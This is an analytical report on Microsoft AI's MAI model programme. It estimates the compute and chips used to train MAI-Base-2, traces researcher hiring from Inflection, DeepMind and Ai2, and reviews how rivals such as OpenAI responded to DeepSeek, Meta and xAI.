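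Counting operations also understates the hardware that a model like MAI-Base-2 needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses under 3% of them for any one token. The rest add nothing to the count but still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 15 GB200s. If Spud is a smaller model that uses more of its parameters at a time, Microsoft reduced the arithmetic partly by using more memory.

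OpenAI must have pre-trained Spud before it announced GPT-5.6 in June, while Microsoft started its run in August, so Microsoft also had the benefit of general improvements in method made in between. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If Microsoft's run came five months after OpenAI's, that trend alone would have cut the requirement by a factor of 6^(5/12), or 2.1, leaving a factor of about 1.9 for Microsoft to explain. That would still be a good result for a young team, but it is a much smaller lead in method than a factor of four suggests.

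Microsoft's training run for MAI-Base-2 was probably three or four times larger than DeepSeek's, which used about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, as implied by figures from the startup Magic, discussed below. Suleyman also told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of DeepSeek's model. Microsoft's published claim, as Le Monde Informatique reported it, was narrower: to reach comparable scores, its method needs 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer operations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

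### Why catching up gets cheaper

If the computing power needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could be matched a year later with 2 × 10²⁵. A company content to follow can therefore use much less computing power than the leaders, and the gap is wider if the leaders' training runs grow tenfold a year, as Suleyman expects. The table shows a follower's run as a share of the leader's current run.

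| Follower's delay | Leader's runs stay the same size | Leader's runs grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64% | 36% |
| 6 months | 41% | 13% |
| 12 months | 17% | 1.7% |

Closing the last few months of the gap with the frontier takes by far the most computing power. Under tenfold growth, a company that wants to be three months behind instead of twelve needs a training run more than 20 times larger. This difference was the basis of Suleyman's old argument for a close second place, and he gave up the saving in computing power when he began aiming for the frontier.

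To get these savings, a follower has to learn the better methods from papers, from people it hires or from its own tests. Microsoft did some of each for MAI-Base-2. It adopted Muon, a published algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and modified it to reduce the traffic between chips. After its engineers made the expert layers run faster, it also replaced the alternating layout of MAI-Base-1 with experts in every layer. According to Microsoft, its new methods need 6.3 to 12.7 times fewer operations than those behind MAI-Base-1.

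Magic, a much smaller company, reported a bigger saving in computation in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It said it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly $0.5 million. It then ran a training job ten times larger, for about $4 million, and the resulting model beat every open base model Magic tested at predicting unseen text. The saving was 45-fold on research papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematics problems. Magic chose those tests, and good prediction does not guarantee a good finished product. But if a company without a large cluster can beat DeepSeek's methods by a factor of 50, Microsoft's factor of 4 to 12 is weak evidence of how it compares with OpenAI or Anthropic, which have had longer to find the same savings and don't publish most of them.

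The leaders have also kept improving as training has become cheaper. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Microsoft's log-perplexity fell by 0.059 between its two base models. To match OpenAI's recent rate, Microsoft would have to repeat that improvement every four and a half months.

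### When an efficient method could move the frontier

A company that finds a way to train with less computing power can match its old model using fewer chips, or use the same chips to train a better one. Microsoft did some of both, putting part of the gain into a larger model. Training MAI-Base-2 still took 14.6 million chip-hours, about three and a half times as many as the main run for MAI-Base-1.

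Microsoft's progress between its last two models suggests how much it could gain by scaling up further. MAI-Base-2 was trained with about 4.3 times as many operations as its predecessor, using methods 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient. The old methods would therefore have needed 27 to 55 times the predecessor's operations to produce the new model, which equals 4.8 to 5.8 doublings. The score on OpenAI's test improved by 0.059, an average of 0.010 to 0.012 per doubling.

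If Microsoft had trained MAI-Base-2 with four times the computing power, as much as OpenAI supposedly used for Spud, its score would have improved from 0.819 to between 0.794 and 0.799 (lower is better). That is well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.828) but behind GPT-6 Astra (0.783), which OpenAI had already released in September. Microsoft would have needed 7 to 12 times the computing power to match GPT-6 Astra, and 25 to 50 times to match November's GPT-6.2 Astra.

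These figures are rough. Microsoft measured its efficiency on its own tests, and gains usually shrink as a model's predictions approach the best possible. Both companies will also find better methods before Microsoft can assemble that many chips. Still, the calculation suggests that Microsoft's efficiency would not have put it first in 2026, even with OpenAI's earlier budget.

The outcome would be different if Microsoft had discovered a method the leading laboratories lack. A laboratory with ten times Microsoft's computing power could adopt it and benefit immediately, while Microsoft would have to buy chips first. Muon and expert layers don't look like such a discovery, because both were already public.

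Kaplan and Suleyman differ on how much the size of a single run matters. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. At the pace of MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's 16,000 chips would perform that many operations in about four months. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, Microsoft's cluster is already big enough for the final run, and the company would be limited by the number of chips it can spare for the work before and after that run.

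### Whose chips they were

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on a cluster that Microsoft operates within Azure, using Nvidia GB200s, the same kind of chip that cloud customers rent. Even if Microsoft bought the chips specially for MAI, it could have rented them to customers instead, and it had customers waiting.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has said that research gets new chips after Copilot but before Azure. Those who went without chips because of MAI were therefore mostly Azure customers, a group that includes AI laboratories as well as ordinary companies.

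The design of MAI's cluster suggests that OpenAI or another AI laboratory would have been a natural customer for it if Microsoft had offered it whole. Thousands of chips on one fast network are most valuable for training large models, and few companies other than AI laboratories do that. A bank running a chatbot could make do with a few dozen chips almost anywhere. But Microsoft could also have divided the cluster among smaller customers or used it to answer Copilot requests, and the long contracts it already has with its largest customers made it less dependent on finding another large one.

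Buying more chips may also not increase the world's supply by the same number. Nvidia can't raise production at short notice, so an order from Microsoft partly delays deliveries to other buyers. Suppose an extra order for 16,000 chips leads manufacturers to produce 4,000 more than they otherwise would. The other 12,000 would have gone to other buyers, perhaps a cloud company that rents to OpenAI. Over several years manufacturers can build more factories, so the share of an order that adds to supply should grow.

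If MAI uses chips that Azure could have rented out, Microsoft can lease replacements from a smaller cloud company, as it has done on a large scale, so a shortage at Microsoft does not mean an equal shortage for its customers. The smaller company then has fewer chips for its other customers, and it becomes very hard to tell who ultimately goes without.

### MAI's share of Microsoft's capacity

Microsoft doesn't publish a count of its AI chips, but its revenue and spending allow two rough estimates of MAI's share.

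OpenAI brought Microsoft about $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, when Microsoft was training MAI-Base-2. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, one chip earns about $8,800 a quarter. If all the revenue paid for chips, OpenAI was renting the equivalent of about 1.1 million. If half the revenue came from revenue-sharing payments, storage and other services, it was renting about 570,000. Microsoft used 16,000 chips to train MAI-Base-2, which is between 1.4% and 2.8% of the number OpenAI was renting. At $2 per chip-hour, the percentages would be half as large.

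Capital spending leads to a similar estimate. Ehsan put Microsoft's capital spending for the year to June 2026 at $115.95 billion. If half of that went on AI chips and the equipment around them, at $50,000 per installed chip, Microsoft added almost 1.2 million chips that year, and MAI's cluster was 1.4% of them. The spending is evidence of how much computing power Microsoft could supply, but not of how much MAI received, because most of it would have happened anyway to serve Azure and Copilot.

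Both estimates count only the cluster used for one training run, so they understate the size of the whole programme. Microsoft's researchers were also testing other ideas at the same time, post-training smaller models and serving the finished ones to customers. If the main run used only a fifth of MAI's chips, the division had 80,000, equivalent to 7–14% of what OpenAI was renting. That would make it a serious competitor for capacity, and the available figures don't rule this out.

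### Maia chips and cheaper answers

Microsoft's own chip, Maia 200, could ease the shortage. Microsoft trained both MAI base models on Nvidia hardware, and its claims for Maia are about running models after training. But running models on Maia chips can free Nvidia chips for other work, including training.

Whether Microsoft's Maia 200 chip adds to total computing power depends on what is scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes both Maia 200 and Nvidia's chips, and both need the same kind of fast memory. If manufacturing capacity or memory is the bottleneck, each Maia chip partly displaces an Nvidia chip that another buyer would have received. If electricity is the bottleneck, a more efficient chip adds to supply. Microsoft AI reported a 1.4-fold gain in work per watt for its models on Maia 200. With that gain, a data centre that needed 100 megawatts to serve those models would need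 about 71, leaving about 29 for other work.

Maia can't be credited entirely to the MAI programme, because Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023, before Suleyman joined. MAI contributes the extra gain from designing the model and the chip together. Without MAI, Microsoft could have tuned the chip for OpenAI's models, to which it also has rights.

Replacing a large model with a smaller one can free more computing capacity than new chips add. Answering a request takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so MAI-Thinking-1, with 35 billion active parameters, needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Suppose, for illustration, that it replaces a supplier's model with 140 billion active parameters, which needs 2.8 × 10¹¹. Microsoft would then save 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and after 33 trillion tokens the savings would equal the 7 × 10²⁴ operations used to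 train the base model. A service producing one trillion tokens a day would reach that point in about a month.

If experiments and post-training took five times as much computing power as the base model, the total would be six times as large, and recovering it would take more than six months. By then Microsoft may want a new model, which would need computing power of its own. A programme that only built replacements needing little computing power to train could plausibly free more chips than it used, but one that kept enlarging its training runs to compete at the frontier probably couldn't.

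### What this means under each baseline

If Microsoft had rented out the 16,000 chips, OpenAI or Anthropic would have had them. Had OpenAI rented them all, the computing power it rented from Microsoft would have grown by 1.4–2.8%, and its total by a smaller percentage, since it also uses other suppliers. If its progress had sped up in proportion, a 100-day project would have finished up to three days sooner. Adding all the chips to one training run would have helped that run far more, but OpenAI could already have moved 16,000 chips to it from less urgent work.

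The loss would affect Anthropic more. Its commitment to Microsoft averages about $1.7 billion a quarter, enough to rent about 190,000 chips at $4 an hour each, and MAI's cluster would add about 8% to that number. Because the commitment began in November 2026, after Microsoft had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, this comparison applies better to MAI's next run than to its last one.

Laboratories also use many of their chips to answer customers' requests. If OpenAI would have used half of MAI's 16,000 chips that way, the programme took 8,000 chips from training at OpenAI and added 16,000 to training at Microsoft. The total computing power used to train large models can therefore rise even in the rental baseline, though most of the added power went into abilities that OpenAI already had.

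These totals do not change under the funding baseline, because another laboratory would have used the same chips in much the same way. Under the ordinary-business baseline, MAI added up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the world's training of large models, using chips that would otherwise have served Azure's customers or Copilot's users. OpenAI and Anthropic lost no computing power directly, but they would have faced more competition for it if the customers Microsoft turned away went to the other clouds they use.

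In 2026, MAI's use of chips probably neither slowed the leaders by more than a few days nor made new abilities arrive sooner. Later runs could matter more. If Microsoft's largest run grows tenfold in a year, as Suleyman expects of the frontier, it will need about 61,000 chips like today's for 100 days, or 5–11% of what OpenAI was renting in autumn 2026. Better chips would reduce that number. If Kaplan is right that 10²⁶ operations can be enough, Microsoft could stay competitive with the cluster it already has, and going without those chips would hardly affect its rivals.

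## Where Microsoft's AI researchers came from

Microsoft hired many of its AI researchers in groups that had already worked together. It took on almost all the staff of the startup Inflection in 2024, about two dozen people from Google DeepMind in 2025, and at least ten from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, in 2026. The DeepMind recruits came mainly to work on Copilot, so they probably contributed little at first to Microsoft's frontier models. The Ai2 group is the clearest case of Microsoft bringing new people into the frontier race, although changes in Ai2's funding might have led its researchers to leave anyway.

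### Who joined and who left

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business and hired most of Inflection's staff (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*). *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, describes the share as "almost all" but omits the exact number. Karén Simonyan, another Inflection founder, became chief scientist of Microsoft AI and later of the superintelligence team.

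Suleyman then recruited from his old laboratory, DeepMind. Dominic King and three others arrived in December 2024, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*. Three more followed in February 2025. Dyos (2025) reported in *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google* that two of them, Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos, had led work on a tool that turns text into a podcast. By July, Microsoft had hired 24 people from DeepMind in recent months. The best known was Amar Subramanya, former head of engineering for Google's Gemini models, according to Kanchwala (2025) in *Microsoft Hires 24 AI Executives From Google's DeepMind Team*.

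| When | Where they came from | Number | Known work at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection | Almost all staff | Leading Microsoft AI; consumer products |
| December 2024 | Google DeepMind | 4 | King runs the AI health unit |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3 | Mostly audio |
| By July 2025 | Google DeepMind | About 24 | Mostly Copilot and other consumer products |
| March to May 2026 | Ai2 | At least 10 | Superintelligence team, including post-training |
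| September 2026 | AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research lab | About 50 | Agents and models |

The July figure may include the three people from February. Leaving Inflection aside, the table accounts for roughly 90 people.

Microsoft has not disclosed the size of the superintelligence team. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 11,000 people, but for the separate Copilot organisation under Jacob Andreou. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped found AI Frontiers, wrote in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that Microsoft AI was "much larger" than his own lab of about 50. This gives a rough lower bound and suggests hundreds of people.

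Some of the most prominent recruits have left. Apple announced in December 2025 that it had hired Subramanya, about five months after he joined Microsoft. Langford left in autumn 2026, soon after his lab became part of Microsoft AI, and wrote that the other founding leaders had come to "a similar conclusion".

Microsoft also lost senior people from other parts of the company. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Anthropic had hired the president of Microsoft's AI platform. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, announced his departure around the start of October. Neither worked for Suleyman's team, so their departures are weak evidence of whether MAI can keep its researchers.

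### Hiring from a competitor

A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Microsoft does not add to the number of people building large models. Windows Central noted that Microsoft made its 2025 hires despite DeepMind's non-compete clauses, which could come with a year of paid leave. A researcher who sits out that year works for neither company, so total effort can fall for a while.

Many of the 2025 recruits also moved away from frontier work. In *Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot*, Jackson (2025) wrote that their new division was responsible for consumer products, and Kanchwala reported that the recruits included product specialists as well as researchers and engineers. An engineer who leaves Gemini to improve Copilot slows Google slightly without speeding up anyone else's models. Some recruits from competitors did move into frontier work. Goldman and Kahn reported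 that the superintelligence team included people from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic when Microsoft announced it that November.

DeepMind lost less than 1% of its several thousand employees to Microsoft in that wave. That percentage understates the loss of someone like Subramanya, who knew how all the parts of the Gemini effort fitted together. But Google had other senior engineers and kept releasing strong models, and Microsoft had little time to benefit from Subramanya before Apple hired him.

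*11 executives and researchers who left Google in 2025* reports that at least 11 AI and cloud leaders left Google for competitors that year, and that most of the significant departures went to Microsoft. In June 2026, however, two of Google's most famous researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week: Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

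Those two moves affect how to count Microsoft's earlier hires. Without MAI, some of the people who left DeepMind for Microsoft might have stayed, but others might have joined OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, Microsoft kept those others from joining a company closer to the frontier than Microsoft was.

### Hiring from outside the frontier race

Inflection is hard to classify. It trained its own large models and compared them with OpenAI's, but the Competition and Markets Authority found that it put little competitive pressure on other developers and would have struggled to achieve its ambitions. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. Without the 2024 deal, Microsoft might have kept funding the same team at a separate company, as in the funding baseline, or the team might have broken up and its members joined other laboratories. Either way, most of them would probably have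 kept building AI models. Microsoft changed their prospects mainly by giving them far more chips.

The Ai2 researchers had been less involved in the AI race. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring four of the institute's former leaders. Farhadi had been its chief executive and Sophie Lebrecht its chief operating officer. Hanna Hajishirzi co-led OLMo, Ai2's main family of language models, and Ranjay Krishna led work on models that handle images as well as text. By May, Microsoft had hired at least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the OLMo team, and all of them had joined Suleyman's superintelligence team.

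Ai2 had nearly 300 staff in November 2024, according to The Letter Two (2024), so the ten people who joined Microsoft were only about 3% of the institute. But they were a much larger share of the people there who knew how to build a large language model. They also help Microsoft with post-training, which a spokesperson told GeekWire is part of the group's work. Microsoft's first reasoning model suggests that this is where the company has the most to learn.

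Outside researchers may lose more from the move from Ai2 to Microsoft than Google lost when its engineers left. Ai2 releases its models' weights, training data, code and evaluation tools, so anyone can study how a change in the data alters the finished model. Microsoft published a detailed technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, but not the training data. If the former Ai2 researchers make their next discovery at Microsoft, fewer outsiders will be able to check it or build on it.

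Ai2's open work still continued through its $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which Noah Smith led and which got a new computing cluster that spring. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna also kept their posts at the University of Washington, so they can still teach and supervise students. That matters because Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after universities lost AI professors to industry between 2004 and 2018, their students founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. Professors who split their time between a university and Microsoft should do less harm than those who leave altogether, though students will probably see less of them.

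Microsoft was only one of the reasons these researchers left. Ai2's main funder was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual projects that the institute must propose, and people familiar with the change expected the funder to favour practical uses of AI over building foundation models. The chair of Ai2's board said Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier, where companies were spending billions. So another large developer might well have hired Farhadi if Microsoft had not. But Microsoft is based near Seattle, which made it easier for the three professors to keep their university posts. Some of them might have stayed in academic research if the only offers had come from San Francisco.

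### A transfer from inside Microsoft

AI Frontiers had spent three years at Microsoft Research, mostly building software agents and studying new ways to train models, often without enough chips. Moving it to Microsoft AI should have added about 50 researchers to the frontier programme without taking any from other companies. Langford wrote that the move went badly. He described the philosophy of Microsoft AI's former Inflection leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research", and said he could not even get them to consider new methods seriously.

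If this is accurate, it supports the view that MAI replicates. A lab that enlarges known designs and improves its data can come close to the leaders, but it is less likely to find a method they lack. Langford cited the Full Bandwidth Transformer as an example, a design he helped develop that feeds a model's internal results back into it. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reported that one-billion-parameter models of this type matched or nearly matched ordinary ones trained on about 50% more text.

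Langford had reason to be unhappy with the reorganisation, and his account seems too sweeping. Microsoft AI did do research, though cautiously. It tested many design changes on small models before training its two base models, and it modified the Muon training algorithm for the second. When Langford's lab arrived in early September 2026, Microsoft was already pre-training MAI-Base-2, and it would not have been sensible to change the design halfway through. A result from a one-billion-parameter model may also shrink or disappear in a model with 80 times as many active parameters.

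According to EconoTimes, Microsoft Research's web page says the lab joined Microsoft AI and continues its work under Ece Kamar. Microsoft may therefore have kept most of the 50 people but lost those who set their research direction. If the founders join another frontier developer, the reorganisation will have strengthened one of MAI's competitors.

### Newcomers to AI research

A company can also train people who have never worked in AI research. A database engineer can learn to keep a training cluster running, and a doctor can write and grade the questions used to train a medical model. Once trained, these people add to the total number of AI researchers without taking any from another organization.

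News reports rarely mention such moves because they cover people who are already well known. Microsoft had a large pool to draw from. Kanchwala reported that the company had laid off more than 15,000 employees in 2025 and was urging the rest to improve their AI skills, but that doesn't show how many moved into model development. Employees who did move could outnumber the recruits from DeepMind and Ai2, but they would add less at first than their numbers suggest because experienced researchers would have to spend time teaching them.

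### Did Microsoft push up pay?

Microsoft reportedly spent $650 million on the Inflection arrangement, a figure given in both Kanchwala's article and TMTPost's *与 OpenAI 分手后，微软 AI 等待灵魂人物*. That is $13 million per person if 50 people moved, or $6.5 million if 100 did. Employees did not earn these sums, because the payments that the Competition and Markets Authority described include a licence to Inflection's technology and a fee for waiving legal claims over the hiring. The regulator redacted the amounts.

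There isn't even a total for the DeepMind recruits. Fudzilla's *Microsoft raids Deepmind for AI talent* (2025) said that Suleyman promised smaller teams, less bureaucracy and more pay than DeepMind offered, but it didn't say how much more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google’s Talent Pool* also mentioned a start-up culture as part of the appeal. Some recruits may have moved for that culture, or because they had worked with Suleyman before, in which case Microsoft would not have needed to outbid everyone to get them.

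An extra bidder can raise pay even when nobody changes jobs. Suppose DeepMind would pay a researcher up to $10 million a year, and the next most interested company would pay $4 million. DeepMind can keep the researcher for slightly more than $4 million. If Microsoft then offers $7 million, DeepMind has to pay more than $7 million, and the only change is a larger salary. But if Meta would have offered $9 million anyway, Microsoft's bid makes no difference.

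Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, and Windows Central linked OpenAI's decision to revise its pay that summer to Meta's recruitment, not Microsoft's. Microsoft therefore probably had little effect on pay for the few dozen researchers Meta wanted most. It could have had more effect on pay for experienced engineers Meta did not pursue, particularly at Google. The best test would compare raises at Google, which lost people mainly to Microsoft, with raises at Apple, which lost them mainly to Meta, but neither company publishes those figures.

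Higher pay would not slow the leading laboratories much. Paying 20 researchers an extra $3 million each would cost $60 million a year, about what it would have cost to rent the chips for MAI-Base-2's pre-training at $4 per chip-hour. Large developers can afford many times that amount, but a university or a nonprofit like Ai2 can't, so higher pay weakens open research more than it weakens Microsoft's competitors.

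Money does not guarantee that people stay, either. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, a prominent researcher at the company, had been waiting to leave until it launched its Muse models. If the company with the largest offers has trouble keeping people, departures from Microsoft are weak evidence that Microsoft has unusual problems.

### How know-how moves with people

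The Inflection deal shows what a company loses when its researchers leave. Inflection kept its models and code, since Microsoft's licence to them was not exclusive. But the software alone was evidently not enough, because the two companies also agreed that Microsoft would lend back some of the former employees to provide technical support. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the development team is the core of such a business, because its existing technology can quickly become obsolete without further work.

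Studies of other industries suggest that people who change employers are more likely to keep performing well if they move with colleagues. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed star analysts at investment banks who changed employers. Those who moved alone, or to a weaker firm, did worse for at least five years, while those who brought colleagues showed no significant decline. AI researchers do different work from stock analysts, but training a large model depends even more on a team whose members know each other's tools and habits. On this evidence, Microsoft should have got more from the Inflection and Ai2 groups than from the same number of people hired individually.

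In a study of engineers who changed companies, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu found that companies learned most from recruits whose expertise was far from the company's own, and that companies with less settled habits learned more. Microsoft AI had few settled habits in 2024, when Inflection's staff arrived and brought their own. By late 2026 it had an established way of building models, which may be one reason Langford's ideas had so little influence.

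It is harder to show that any particular method came to Microsoft from a competitor. MAI-Base-1 arranges some of its layers like Google's Gemma 3, but Google had published that design, so Microsoft didn't need former DeepMind staff to copy it. People who change jobs aren't allowed to take confidential documents, but they can't easily forget which expensive experiments failed, and a new laboratory can save months by not repeating them. That knowledge helps a laboratory that is behind catch up, but it doesn't by itself produce anything the former employer lacks.

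### If AI systems do more of the research

AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories and run a growing share of the experiments, so a few dozen human recruits may matter less than they would have in 2024. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

Whether AI makes researchers matter less depends on which part of the work is left to them. If AI does 80% of the work on each project and people do the other 20%, one person can direct five projects in the time that one used to take. If that person leaves, the laboratory loses five projects instead of one. Someone who can tell which experiments are worth running becomes more valuable, while someone who mainly writes code becomes easier to replace. The Ai2 group would then matter more, because its leaders spent years deciding what to try with little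 computing power.

The number of available chips limits this multiplication. A researcher with five good ideas but enough chips to test only one gets one result. If AI systems also become better than people at choosing experiments, the best researchers will lose much of their value, and a laboratory's progress will depend on its chips and the models it can use.

MAI would then have a different weakness, because its own models trail the leaders' and researchers who relied on them would have poorer AI assistants. Microsoft can reduce this disadvantage by using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as its engineers already do for coding. But those companies may use stronger models internally before they sell them. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research cover unreleased models, though the public terms don't make clear whether MAI may use those models to develop its own. If it may not, hiring researchers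 from those companies could not close the gap, because they cannot bring the models with them.

### Hires and offers that nobody reports

GeekWire named four people from Ai2 in March 2026 and at least ten in May. Some may have left Ai2 between the two reports, but in May GeekWire described the departures as more numerous than previously known. If Seattle reporters needed two months to find most of a group from a well-known local institute, they have probably missed many individual hires from elsewhere, especially junior ones.

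Refused offers are even harder to find. A researcher who turns Microsoft down may use the offer to get a raise, or may stay because their current employer provides more chips or a better project. In the second case, Microsoft's offer has led a competitor to move resources, which could speed up one of its projects and slow down another. A list of completed hires misses these effects and makes Microsoft look more attractive than it is, because it leaves out everyone who said no.

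Applications for US work visas show the base salaries of some foreign employees, but not the shares and bonuses that make up much of a senior researcher's pay. To measure Microsoft's effect properly, you would need to know which other offers each recruit had and what their old employer promised them to stay. Recruiters and the companies have that information, but they also have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

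## What happened when other companies entered the race

The effects of Microsoft's job offers are mostly hidden, but the leading laboratories responded more openly to some earlier competitors. After DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's models in January 2025, OpenAI promised to bring releases forward. After Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers that summer, OpenAI raised their pay. The effect of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to separate from the effects of other rivals, and Amazon's Nova models seem to have changed little. Clear responses to MAI are hard to find, but Microsoft's best models are too new for that to mean much.

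### DeepSeek: a copy that made OpenAI hurry

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, so R1 reproduced an existing ability. But DeepSeek also let anyone download the model, and within a week its app was the most popular free one in Apple's App Store.

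OpenAI's Sam Altman replied a week after the release in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He called the new competition "legit invigorating" and added, "we will pull up some releases". Heads of leading laboratories rarely say outright that a competitor will make their lab move faster.

Four days later OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini. Wired reported that OpenAI had moved the date forward because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). The change can't have been large. ThePrint's *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* reported that on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had said o3-mini was final and would launch in a couple of weeks. It launched two weeks later. R1 may have prevented a delay, but it could not have shortened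 the training of a model that OpenAI had already finished.

R1 may have had more effect on the price. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63% less than it had charged for o1-mini, according to figures in *Reasoning in High Gear*. Some of that discount was probably already planned, because OpenAI had presented o3-mini in December as a cheaper model.

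Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman also conceded OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". The "wrong side of history" in the headline referred to OpenAI keeping its technology closed. Altman said then that a new policy on openness was not OpenAI's highest priority, but about six months later the company released two open-weight models. He also said that computing power mattered "more now than ever before", so DeepSeek's efficiency had not persuaded OpenAI to buy fewer chips.

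R1 is the most useful precedent for MAI because it only replicated what OpenAI had done. A competitor can therefore make the leader hurry, at least by a few days, without showing any new ability.

### Meta: higher pay before any new model

Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025 and tried to staff it with researchers from other companies. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta, according to Burleigh (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*.

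After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said the company was adjusting pay and that its leaders were talking around the clock to people with offers, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. In August, Altman announced special awards for about a third of the workforce, citing "movement in the market". Key researchers were to receive millions of dollars over two years, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that by early 2026 OpenAI had also shortened the time new employees must wait to own their shares and had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

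Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which comes to $6 billion for about 4,000 employees. Meta can't be responsible for all of it, because OpenAI already paid well and its shares were rising in value. Paying in shares also takes little cash away from chips, since most of the cost falls on the company's other owners, including Microsoft.

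Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, refused to raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers. Anthropic had less reason to react because it was losing few people. Amodei said that fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies, and Burleigh reported that it had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

All this happened before Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. An entrant can therefore affect its rivals nearly a year before anyone can test its work. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

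Pressure from Meta made OpenAI want to release products sooner, but it also had another effect. In the same memo, Chen argued that the company had become too concerned with keeping pace with competitors, and called skirmishes with Meta "the side quest" and AGI the main quest. If OpenAI followed that advice, Meta's arrival could have delayed some products while moving effort towards the frontier.

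### xAI and shorter safety tests

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company built one of the world's largest training clusters within about a year and a half. Its Grok 3 model topped LMArena's text ranking in February 2025. By July 2026 xAI had fallen somewhat behind. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

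The best evidence that xAI affected a rival concerns safety testing. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process said the newer tests were less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

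Automated tests might explain part of the reduction, and competition from Google alone might have caused the rest. But the sources named Meta, whose Llama 4 models, released that April, scored only 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, far below the 52 that Muse Spark reached a year later. If the sources were right, OpenAI was hurrying partly because of a company whose models at the time were poor. Like Microsoft now, Meta had money, chips and an enormous number of users.

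OpenAI also said in a 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous AI abilities, that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

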